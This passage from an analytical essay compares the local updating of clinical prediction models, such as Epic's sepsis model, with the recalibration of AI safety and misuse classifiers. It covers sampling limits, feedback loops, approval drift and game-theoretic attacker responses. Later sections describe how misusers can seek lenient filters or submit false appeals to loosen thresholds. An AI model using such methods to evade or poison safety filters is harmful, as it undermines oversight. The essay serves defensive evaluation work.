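The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across these health systems, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The new version was better at every site and every threshold.

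Tuning did not make the scores interchangeable, however. If all four systems had aimed for 60% sensitivity, a patient who scored 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not in the other three. The scores run from 0 to 100 but aren't probabilities, and each hospital still had to find its own threshold after tuning. A deployer that refits a safety classifier should also expect to find a separate threshold for each population.

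The new version also works best where sepsis is easiest to predict. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, where patients are sicker and sepsis tends to develop later in the stay. Local tuning seems to have left much of the performance gap between easier and harder settings.

### How much of the improvement came from tuning

Local tuning may not explain all of the rise in AUROC, because Epic changed several other things at the same time, including the type of model. The first version was a regression model, which adds up weighted predictors. The second uses boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Such models can use combinations of symptoms that a simple sum does not account for.

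The predictors and training labels also changed. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could give a patient a high score because a doctor had already begun treatment. Its training labels came from billing records. The second version was trained on labels based on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires suspected infection and failing organs. Wong and colleagues used the same definition to evaluate both versions, which gave the second an advantage whether or not it had been tuned to the hospital. The second version's alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of the tests and treatments that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, although sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

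Because all four health systems had tuned the model, Wong and colleagues say they can't comment on how it performs without tuning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) provide part of the comparison between tuned and untuned versions in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the untuned version silently in three hospitals around Boston, over 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned sites. At a score of 25, the threshold Epic suggests for a first evaluation, it caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

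This suggests that the new design accounts for much of the improvement, but tuning may still have helped. The tuned sites differed from one another by as much as 0.10 in AUROC, which could hide a gain of several hundredths from tuning. The two studies also measured organ failure in slightly different ways. A convincing test would run the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, and none of these studies did that.

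Another pair of figures probably exaggerates the benefit of local training, because the two studies calculated AUROC differently. When Tuttle and colleagues also judged the untuned model on its individual predictions, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report 0.84 for a locally trained version with the same eight-hour window. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so the model had to pick out the patients who would develop sepsis from among people who had been in hospital equally long. Dutta and colleagues give one figure for predictions from all stages of the stay, which probably raises it, because most sepsis begins soon after arrival, when scores also tend to be highest.

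The usual method, which judges each hospital stay as a whole, makes a model look better for a different reason. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. For everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. When each prediction was counted separately, only about 4% of the untuned model's alerts were correct. The same problem arises with a filter that scores every message in a long conversation. A deployer could make a local adjustment look successful just by counting conversations for the new version and messages for the old one.

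### Labels that move the result

Dutta and colleagues' main finding concerns the sepsis labels. Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group in the Boston area, trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. The researchers then ran it silently on 198,494 later encounters and scored its predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is common in clinical research, SEP-1 is the basis for US hospital quality reports, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the Adult Sepsis Event to track cases.

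| Definition | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model, patients and hospitals were the same in every row, yet the AUROC varied by 0.09, almost as much as it did between the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study. A hospital that wanted to show its local version was better than the vendor's could produce much of the apparent improvement by choosing its definition carefully.

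A model can also learn the wrong thing from its labels. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains how this affected the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Tuning such a model on another hospital's records would have fitted it more closely to how that hospital's clinicians recognise sepsis, including which cases they tend to miss.

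A deployer can easily make this mistake because its most readily available labels are the posts its moderators removed and the blocks its users appealed. If the moderators don't understand Singlish insults, a filter refitted on their decisions will learn to allow those insults, and it will look accurate when the deployer tests it against more of their decisions.

The Boston data also show that one local threshold can be far from the best setting for a particular group. The score that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. The AUROC within that group was only 0.75, because the comparison no longer included people well enough to go home, who were the easiest to rule out. A deployer that measures its filter on all traffic can be misled in the same way if most of the traffic is small talk that no filter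 would flag.

### Which deployers are in a similar position

Local recalibration has worked best in medicine when a model already ranked local patients well but had the wrong overall risk level or threshold, as with the COVID-19 and breast cancer models. The admission models that failed in a new hospital ranked its patients poorly and needed retraining. A deployer can check how well a safety classifier ranks requests by labelling a sample of its own traffic and calculating the AUROC before changing the threshold. If harmful requests don't score higher than harmless ones in that sample, the deployer should raise the problem with the provider or consider refitting the classifier.

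The sample has to contain enough harmful requests, which many deployers would struggle to collect. Riley and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 100 events for testing a medical model on new data, and a more recent proposal of 200 for judging its calibration. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a deployer would have to label about two million random requests to find 200. Mass General Brigham, by contrast, had 5,832 sepsis cases in less than six months and got most of its labels automatically from records it already kept.

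When there are few harmful examples, the lung-transplant results support changing one parameter rather than fifteen, and safety classifiers usually have far more than fifteen. Local training helped Tan and colleagues in Singapore, but they had tens of thousands of training texts.

Labels for safety classifiers are usually less dependable than those in the best medical studies. People don't dispute whether a patient died, and they rarely dispute a laboratory test for a virus. Whether a comment is harmful is more like whether a patient has sepsis, because reasonable people define it differently. A deployer with a clear written policy and trained labellers can probably do better than Foo and Khoo's crowd workers, who often disagreed about Singlish comments. The deployer should still have a second group label part of the sample. If the two groups disagree on more items than the adjustment is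 supposed to fix, the deployer can't tell whether the adjustment has helped.

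## When updating has made clinical models worse

The lung-transplant model got worse when researchers refitted it on about 60 deaths a quarter, because that was too little data. Updates can also make a model worse when there is plenty of data. Treatment may have changed the records that the new model learns from, reviewers may have approved a series of updates that each made the model slightly worse, or the update may suit conditions that soon end. Safety classifiers can have most of these problems too, though not always in the same form.

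### Too few harmful examples

The advice to test a medical model on new data with at least 100 events, and ideally 200, comes from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. They drew samples of different sizes from a large set of real records and checked how well samples of each size measured the performance of six published models. These numbers are only rules of thumb, and *External validation of clinical prediction models* found them less reliable than simulating the planned study in advance. It also cites another statistician who prefers more than 250 events.

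*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows how small samples can make an accurate model look miscalibrated. It takes a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right, and generates 100 samples, each with 100 simulated patients and about 43 events. The calibration curves for these samples scatter widely around the correct line. A hospital that received one of these samples could easily recalibrate a model that was already correct.

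Updating a model usually takes more events than testing it. The plan for one study of diabetic eye disease, *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss*, required 200 events to test a model and 293 to update it with 19 candidate predictors.

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, which is plausible for a misuse classifier in an ordinary product. The table compares the work needed to measure the filter's two error rates from random traffic. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of relevant examples.

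| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1% | 80% |
| Relevant examples | 10,000 harmless | 100 harmful |
| Random requests to label | About 10,000 | About 10 million |
| Labelling time at 30 seconds each | 83 hours | 42 working years |
| Margin of error | ±0.2 points | ±8 points |

One person could measure over-blocking in about two weeks but would need a whole career to measure misses, and the estimate of misses would still be 40 times less precise.

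This difference pushes local tuning towards looser filters. Suppose a deployer tries a higher threshold that halves the false-positive rate to 0.5% and lowers sensitivity from 80% to 60%. In a million requests, about 5,000 fewer harmless ones are blocked and two more harmful ones get through. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm. But a test on 10,000 random requests would clearly show the drop in false alarms, and nine times out of ten it would contain no harmful requests. The deployer would conclude that loosening the filter does no harm. If it tried a lower threshold instead, it would see the extra false alarms but not the extra harmful requests caught. Even an honest deployer with no commercial reason to loosen its filter could end up doing so.

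### Looking for misses in the right place

A deployer can reduce the labelling work by sampling likely harmful requests more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for this. This works well for checking which requests a higher threshold would release, as in the crime novelists' plan.

Enriched sampling works much less well for finding harmful requests that the filter already misses. Suppose 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones. The filter flags 100,000 requests, including 80 of the harmful ones, so its true sensitivity is 80%. The other 20 are among the 9.9 million requests it doesn't flag. The deployer labels 10,000 requests from each group. Among the flagged requests it finds about eight harmful ones, each representing ten, so it correctly estimates that the filter caught 80. Among the unflagged requests it finds none 98% of the time and concludes that the filter's sensitivity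 is 100%. If it finds one, that request represents 990, and the estimated sensitivity drops to about 7%.

The deployer would do better to search the unflagged requests with another signal, such as user reports, a second classifier or the earlier requests of accounts it later banned. Two detectors can also be used to estimate how many harmful requests both have missed, by the method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. If one catches 80 harmful requests, the other catches 50 and 40 are caught by both, the total is probably about 80 × 50 / 40, or 100. But the calculation assumes that the detectors fail independently, and classifiers trained on similar text probably don't. If that raised the overlap to 48, the estimated total would fall to 83 and the first detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 96%.

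Deployers could also pool their data. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, point out that small hospitals often have too few patients to tell a real decline in a model's performance from chance. They suggest that hospitals monitor and update models together through the networks US hospitals already use to exchange records. If a hundred deployers each labeled 100,000 requests, they could find about 100 harmful ones in total.

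Pooling divides the labelling work among deployments, but it produces an average sensitivity that may not be accurate for any one of them. For example, a filter that misses abuse in Singlish could still score well on a pool of mostly American traffic. A sensible compromise would be to pool harmful examples by type and language, and to measure false alarms locally, where each deployer has plenty of data. The provider, or some other central body, would then decide how far sensitivity may fall.

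### Treatment that hides the risk

Large samples can also mislead if people have acted on the model's predictions. Suppose doctors can observe a certain sign when a patient arrives. Without treatment, 400 of every 1,000 patients with the sign die, compared with 100 of every 1,000 without it. Treatment prevents three-quarters of these deaths. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, and the hospital refits its model on only the newest records after each round of patients.

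| Round | Predicted risk with the sign | Treated? | Deaths per 1,000 with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 400 |

After the first round, patients with and without the sign die equally often, so the refitted model gives the sign no weight. Doctors then stop treating patients who have the sign, and 300 more of every 1,000 such patients die. More data wouldn't help, because the records are accurate and the model fits them correctly.

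Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse the general case. Each new score depends on the last one, because the last one determined who received treatment:

new score = h(old score)

The function h slopes downwards, since a higher score leads to more treatment and so to fewer bad outcomes. If the slope is steep enough at the point where the old and new scores would be equal, the scores end up alternating between two values, as in the table. If it is gentler, they settle on one value. Suppose treatment removes a share of the risk equal to the score, so a score of 40% lowers a 40% risk to 24%. Successive models would give 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and settle near 29%. That figure is correct for patients who receive the treatment that a score of 29% prompts, but a doctor could easily mistake it for the risk without treatment,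 which is still 40%.

Liley and colleagues also prove that better statistical methods don't necessarily solve the problem. They construct a case in which each new method would be more accurate if nobody acted on the scores, but the models perform worse when people do act on them.

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in real records, from before any model was in use. A model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. Sending them home because of that prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

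According to HealthDay (2023), Akhil Vaid and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai simulated the use of prediction models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two health systems. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of surviving patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. If a model with 80% specificity lost a quarter of it, its false-positive rate would double from 20% to 40%.

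Using one model can also distort the data for another. When the simulated hospitals had already been using a model to predict kidney injury, a new model predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Preventing kidney damage also prevents some deaths, so the records no longer show how dangerous the early signs were. When the hospitals used both models at once, each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

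These figures come from simulations, and the loss in a real hospital would depend on how doctors respond. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers advise simulating the updating strategy at every site before using it, and recording when a prediction influences care. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid argues that the findings apply equally outside health care.

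### Healthy models that look broken

Successful treatment can also prompt an unnecessary update. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which a model's real accuracy never changed but its alerts led to effective treatment. A patient saved by an alert counted as a false alarm. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% and its positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain the model or switch it off.

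Applying a model to different patients can have a similar effect. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates the risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who was at risk. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136, after the medical centre started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was only 22. Anyone who retrained the model because of the overall figure would have been trying to fix a model that still worked about as well as before.

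One remedy is to hide the scores of some randomly chosen patients from their doctors, so that the hospital can see what happens without the model's influence. Liley and colleagues list this hold-out group as one possible solution. Ansari and colleagues object that, once a tool has become part of standard care, withholding it may put those patients at risk. They propose estimating the effect of treatment separately and correcting the performance figures for it. This worked well in their simulations, but it requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and nobody can fully test whether the data are complete.

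### Blocked requests and missing outcomes

Safety classifiers have one advantage over these medical models. Blocking a request doesn't change its text, so a reviewer can still decide whether it broke the rules. A deployer can therefore have reviewers label a random sample of blocked and passed requests, without showing them the classifier's verdicts, and get usable labels without letting any blocked request through. A hospital can't so easily find out what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, because treatment can change whether the patient dies.

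The advantage disappears when a deployer uses cheaper labels, such as user reports. Suppose people on a forum use a phrase 1,000 times a month, and other users report 400 of these posts as abuse. The filter learns to block the phrase, so nobody sees the posts and the reports stop. If the deployer then refits the filter on the latest month's reports, the phrase looks harmless, like the sign in the medical example. The filter lets it through and the abuse returns.

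Updating can also make a model underestimate patients' chances of survival. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that helps decide who gets a machine that does the work of the lungs. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers the machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. When the hospital updates the model with the results for such patients, their predicted chance falls to 0%. Even if the machine improves in the meantime, the hospital will have no records showing that these patients would now benefit.

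A filter can get stuck in the same way if the deployer counts every blocked request as harmful. Each refit then reinforces the filter's earlier mistakes. If it had wrongly blocked thousands of questions about medication, for instance, the new version would be trained on those questions as examples of harmful requests. Appeals correct some of these errors, but most users probably rephrase or give up instead of appealing.

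For misuse classifiers, even careful reviewers often can't determine the missing outcome. A tester and a criminal may send the same request for exploit code, so whether it was harmful depends on what they would have done with the answer. The deployer can't find out if the filter blocks the request. If the filter passes it, the deployer could in principle learn the outcome, but few deployers review passed requests and the harm usually occurs somewhere else. A hold-out group would settle the question, but it would require giving dangerous answers to randomly chosen people. Few would accept that for weapons, although a deployer could reasonably do it for mild profanity.

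Safeguards can also interfere with one another, as Vaid's two models did. If a provider bans most accounts that ask about malware, later traffic contains fewer such requests. A local filter refitted on that traffic could become worse at detecting them. The provider could avoid this by keeping old examples in the training data and recording which safeguards were active when it collected each one.

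### Small losses that add up

Another kind of decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep, can happen over a series of non-inferiority trials. In these trials, a new drug passes if it is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the one before it, the standard can fall a long way without any trial failing.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) investigated whether the same thing could happen to medical software under pre-approved change plans. In its simulations, a new version was acceptable if it improved sensitivity or specificity and lowered neither by more than five percentage points. This rule allows sensible trade-offs, but a series of them can lower both measures. Suppose one change lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and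 the next does the reverse. Each new version is acceptable compared with the one before it, but after both changes sensitivity and specificity are each 1.25 points lower than at the start.

The researchers tested several approval policies on a long series of proposals. One policy compares each proposal with the last approved version, and another compares it with the original. A third compares each proposal with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and stops as soon as the proposal fails a comparison.

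The third policy also limits mistakes across the whole series. Every test carries some risk of approving a bad version by chance, and the risks add up when a company can submit a new version every month. The policy therefore has an error budget. Each proposal uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the tests are far enough in the past. Feng and colleagues set the budget so that the expected number of bad approvals would be at most 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. In a variant of the policy, the budget also grows whenever a new version proves clearly better than earlier ones.

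The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version in three of the simulations. Specificity was similar in the first two.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall in quality | Same method, ever more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no changes | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
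| Compare with all versions, limited error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

Comparing each new version only with the last one allowed a fall of about seven points in the first simulation. Comparing with the original prevented most of that fall, but lost gains in the second simulation that other policies kept, because once the software had improved, a worse version could still beat the original and be approved. The policy with an error budget did well in all three simulations, and the variant had almost identical results. Refusing all changes was the safest policy in the first simulation but by far the worst in the third, so critics of uniform filters can also cite this evidence.

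The good results depended on fairly stable conditions. In another simulation, the quality of each version rose and fell over time, and proposals that were worse on average sometimes looked better for a while. The policy with an error budget approved some of them and finished with a specificity of 63.2%, against 77.2% for the original model. The gap averaged over the whole run was much smaller, 68.7% against 71.1%. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before relying on such a policy. They also suggest that experts fully review the model every couple of years, because no automatic policy they studied could control errors indefinitely and still approve good changes quickly.

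Safety classifiers can decline gradually in the same way, especially if a deployer asks for a little more leniency after each wave of complaints. A fixed minimum like the one in the novelists' plan would limit the decline, but a filter that starts well above the minimum could still slip down to it in small steps. Comparing each proposed change with all earlier versions would protect past improvements as well as the minimum.

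Checking an update is harder when harmful examples are rare. With 50 harmful test items and a true sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 points, so a five-point fall after a refit would usually be too small to distinguish from chance. A rule that approved any change without a significant decline would let most such losses through. Feng and colleagues instead require evidence that the new version is acceptable. That is safer, but a deployer with 50 harmful examples could rarely meet the standard.

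Their tests also use freshly collected data each time. A deployer with few harmful examples will be tempted to reuse them, and after enough attempts some version of the classifier will pass by luck. The provider could guard against this by keeping its test set secret and regularly replacing part of it.

### Recalibrating in a quiet season

The simplest updates can fail when the base rate changes faster than the deployer can update the model. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, used the records of one million UK adults to predict who would catch COVID-19 and die of it within 70 days. They built a model on data from January to April 2020 and updated it every three months, testing each version on data from the following three months.

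The study compared recalibrating the baseline death rate, refitting the model on the latest data, and Bayesian updating, which starts from the previous estimates and adjusts them using the new evidence.

The table shows the calibration intercept, which measures whether a model predicts the right number of deaths overall. Zero is ideal, a positive number means the model predicted too few deaths, and a negative number means it predicted too many.

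| Months tested | Never updated | Recalibrated | Refitted | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| February to April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

No method was best throughout. The recalibrated model was badly wrong in the winter because the researchers had adjusted it to the quiet months before. Its intercept was 3.16 on a logarithmic scale, which means that roughly 24 times as many people died as it predicted. The refitted and Bayesian models were accurate during the winter wave but then predicted about three times as many deaths as occurred in the spring, when the model that had not been updated was the most accurate.

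This is weak evidence for leaving models alone. The untouched model had greatly overestimated risk in the autumn, and its success in the spring may have been partly luck. The comparison between methods is also slightly unfair, because the refitted and Bayesian models could use local infection rates as a predictor and the recalibrated model couldn't. In Tanner and colleagues' simulations, every form of updating gave better calibration than none when the death rate drifted steadily up or down, but updating made calibration slightly worse when nothing changed. A deployer therefore needs some idea of whether its traffic is drifting steadily, staying the same or moving in waves.

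Harmful traffic may well come in waves, for example during an election, a war or an outbreak of bullying at a school. Suppose a deployer recalibrates its filter when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and then the rate jumps to 1 in 50. A request that the filter still scores at 1% now has about a 17% chance of being harmful, according to the base-rate correction, but the filter will pass it if the threshold is 5%. The deployer could instead calibrate on a full year of traffic, or limit how far a single update can raise the threshold, but either would cause more false alarms in quiet periods.

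### Accurate predictions without benefit

A model can stay accurate after an update and still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours survive longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

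A hypothetical example shows why the usual measures don't reveal the mistake. Suppose half the patients have one type of tumour, half have the other, and all of them used to receive radiotherapy.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the decision based on it has shortened the lives of the patients it predicted would die first. Conversely, if doctors give extra help to patients with a poor outlook, those patients' outcomes become closer to everyone else's and the AUROC falls, even though patients are better off.

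Good calibration doesn't show that a model helps patients, either. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model stays well calibrated after doctors start using it only if, for every group of patients, the treatment doesn't change or changing it doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a model correctly gives a group a 40% risk of death. If doctors respond with a treatment that works, fewer than 40% die and the prediction is no longer calibrated. It stays calibrated only if 40% still die, in which case the model hasn't helped this group. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

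The theorem doesn't carry over directly to safety classifiers. A filter estimates whether a text is harmful, and blocking the text doesn't make that estimate wrong, so a filter can be useful and stay well calibrated. But its calibration doesn't measure what happens to people after the block. A self-harm filter could recognise every message from a user in crisis and respond with a bare refusal, which might leave the user worse off than an imperfect answer. An abuse filter could lead people to insult one another in code. Recalibrating either filter would improve its scores without addressing the harm.

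van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some doctors or wards get access to the model and others don't, and researchers compare what happens to the patients. Some deployers could run a similar trial for a content filter. A company that serves 200 schools could give 100 of them, chosen at random, a locally adjusted threshold and leave the default in the rest. It could then compare pupils' reports of bullying, their requests for help and the number of lessons that false alarms interrupted. Whole schools would have to change together, because pupils in the same school affect one another. The company would also need to collect these outcomes in the same way in both groups, without relying on the filter's own flags.

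A trial like this would be far less informative for a misuse classifier. Even 200 deployments might not produce one serious attack in a year, and any victims would probably be people outside those deployments. A deployer that loosened its classifier could show that its users were happier, but would have no comparable way to show that nobody else had been harmed.

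## What changes when some users are attackers

Some users of AI systems try to evade detection. They can look for a deployment with a lenient filter, supply false data for its next recalibration, or steal an account that the deployer trusts. A hospital recalibrating a sepsis model doesn't have this problem. Patients don't choose a hospital because its model is weak, and sepsis doesn't become more common where staff raise the alarm threshold, so the hospital can measure how many of its patients have sepsis and adjust the model accordingly. The model's predictions can still distort later data by changing how doctors behave.

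### A base rate that follows the threshold

For a deployer that receives 1 harmful request in 10,000 and counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best filter blocks a request only if the likelihood ratio is at least 101. If misusers hear that the filter is lenient and the harmful share rises to 1 in 1,000, the best threshold drops to about 10.

To estimate the cost of keeping the old setting, suppose the classifier's scores form two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless requests and one for harmful ones, spaced so that one threshold gives the original example's 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate. The first and last columns below show the best thresholds for the two base rates, and the middle column shows a compromise. Costs are per million requests.

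| | Best for 1 in 10,000 | Compromise | Best for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio required | 101 | 32 | 10 |
| Harmful requests caught | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.10% | 0.28% | 0.72% |
| Cost with 100 harmful requests | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,500 |
| Cost with 1,000 harmful requests | 30,700 | 22,600 | 19,400 |

If the deployer keeps its old threshold after the misusers arrive, its costs are nearly 60% higher than they need to be. The deployer might notice the change, because the filter would now catch about 700 harmful requests per million instead of 70. But the misusers who stay are likely to be the ones whose requests get through. If the filter caught only 1% of the 900 new harmful requests, the number caught would rise from 70 to 79, which looks like ordinary variation, while the number missed would rise from 30 to 921.

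### Choosing a threshold against an opponent

Security researchers have studied this problem in software that detects intruders and fraud. *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) objects that decision theory assumes a company's settings don't influence hackers. The cost rule for safety classifiers makes the same assumption when it treats the base rate as fixed. *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) raises a similar objection to how companies set security budgets.

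Game theory instead asks how the opponent will respond to each setting. van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, set out Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's fraud-detection game:

1. The company chooses how much fraud its software will detect. More detection also means more false alarms.
2. A user observes that choice and decides whether to commit fraud.
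3. Fraud earns the user a gain μ, but a user who is caught pays a penalty β.

If the company investigates every alarm and nothing else, and P is the share of fraud that the software detects, then

expected gain from fraud = μ − P × β

Fraud stops being profitable when P reaches μ/β. The base rate isn't in this formula because the company only needs to detect enough fraud to make it unprofitable. Van Binsbergen and Marx found a gap in the original proof and showed that the solution lies at this break-even point, where the user commits no fraud.

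Suppose a misuser gains 80 units from an attack and loses 100 if caught. To deter the attack, the filter has to catch 80% of attacks (the middle column of the table). A deployer that relied on the base rate would first choose 70%, which attracts misusers, and once they arrived would choose 88%, which is stricter than necessary. *Configuration of Detection Software*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's 2004 paper on the fraud game, has a matching result. In most circumstances, decision theory costs firms more than game theory, because it often makes the software too strict or too lenient.

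Frequent recalibration could make this deployer swing between 70% and 88%. At 88% the misusers leave, so the measured base rate falls and the deployer returns to 70%, which brings them back. Van Binsbergen and Marx describe the same cycle between a firm that can inspect a worker and a worker who can shirk. If the firm expects shirking, it always inspects, so the worker stops shirking and the inspections waste money. The outcome is stable only if both choose at random. With a wage of 100, an effort cost of 60 and an inspection cost of 10, the firm inspects 60% of the time and the worker shirks 10% of the time.

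The firm does better if it can commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 60% of the time, because then the worker never shirks. A provider's minimum level of protection could be a similar commitment, since misusers would know that the filter won't loosen when attacks become rare. This is a reason for the provider to set limits even if every deployer is honest and takes all harm to outsiders into account.

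Van Binsbergen and Marx prove that decision analysis gives the same answer as game theory if the attacker sees the setting before acting and has a single best response to it. For this to work, the analyst has to replace the fixed base rate with a prediction of how attackers will respond to each threshold. The two approaches differ when both sides choose at the same time and the solution requires them to act at random. Even then, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan found that decision theory leads to no higher costs than game theory if the two recommended settings are close enough. Decision theory also requires only an estimate of how common attacks are, while game theory requires the attackers' gains and penalties. These are hard to estimate. Few deployers, for example, could say what a misuser gains from help with malware.

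Even without good numbers, the game suggests that penalties matter as much as thresholds. A misuser whose request is blocked misses the gain μ and also suffers the penalty β, so an attack breaks even when the filter catches a share μ/(μ + β). If the gain is 80 and a banned user loses only 1 by opening a new account, the filter has to catch 80/81, or nearly 99%. To do that, the classifier in the table would have to block about 9% of harmless requests. If the misuser would instead lose a job worth 320, catching 20% would be enough.

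Strict thresholds may have another benefit that these figures leave out. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) points out that they force attackers to weaken their attacks to stay unnoticed. It also warns against predictable rules, because if a company investigates only its most valuable targets, attackers can safely go after moderately valuable ones. The same could happen if a provider audited only its largest deployers.

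Some researchers recommend changing the threshold at random. In *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012), the defender's best strategy under certain conditions is to pick from a set of thresholds with equal probability. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) describes work suggesting that random thresholds can push attackers towards less efficient attacks. Randomizing seems a poor fit for most AI products, because honest users would find the same request blocked one day and allowed the next, and attackers who face no real penalty could keep trying until they met a lenient threshold.

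### False labels

Local recalibration also gives users some influence over the filter, because the deployer may learn from their reports and appeals. When harmful requests are rare, a few false labels can change the result a great deal. If two deployers each estimate their base rate from a million labelled requests, and each wrongly accepts 50 dishonest appeals from users who say their blocked requests were harmless, the estimate falls by a larger proportion for the deployer with fewer harmful requests.

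| | 1 harmful in 10,000 | 1 harmful in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 20,000 |
| Harmful requests counted | 50 | 19,950 |
| Likelihood ratio required, before | 101 | 0.495 |
| Likelihood ratio required, after | 202 | 0.496 |

The first deployer now requires twice as much evidence before it blocks a request, although only 0.005% of its labels are wrong. The second deployer's filter hardly changes.

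A deployer that sets its threshold by sensitivity is also vulnerable. Suppose it has 50 harmful examples and chooses a threshold that catches 40 of them, or 80%. If the ten lowest-scoring examples are falsely labeled harmless, the deployer sees only 40 harmful examples and chooses a threshold that catches 32. It still measures 80% sensitivity, but the true sensitivity on the original 50 is 64%.

False labels can lead an approval test to pass an unsafe change or block a safe one. The strict test for a misuse classifier approves a change only if none of about 3,000 newly released requests is labeled harmful. If 0.2% are in fact harmful, six false "harmless" labels are enough to get the change approved. If the change is safe, one false "harmful" label is enough to block it.

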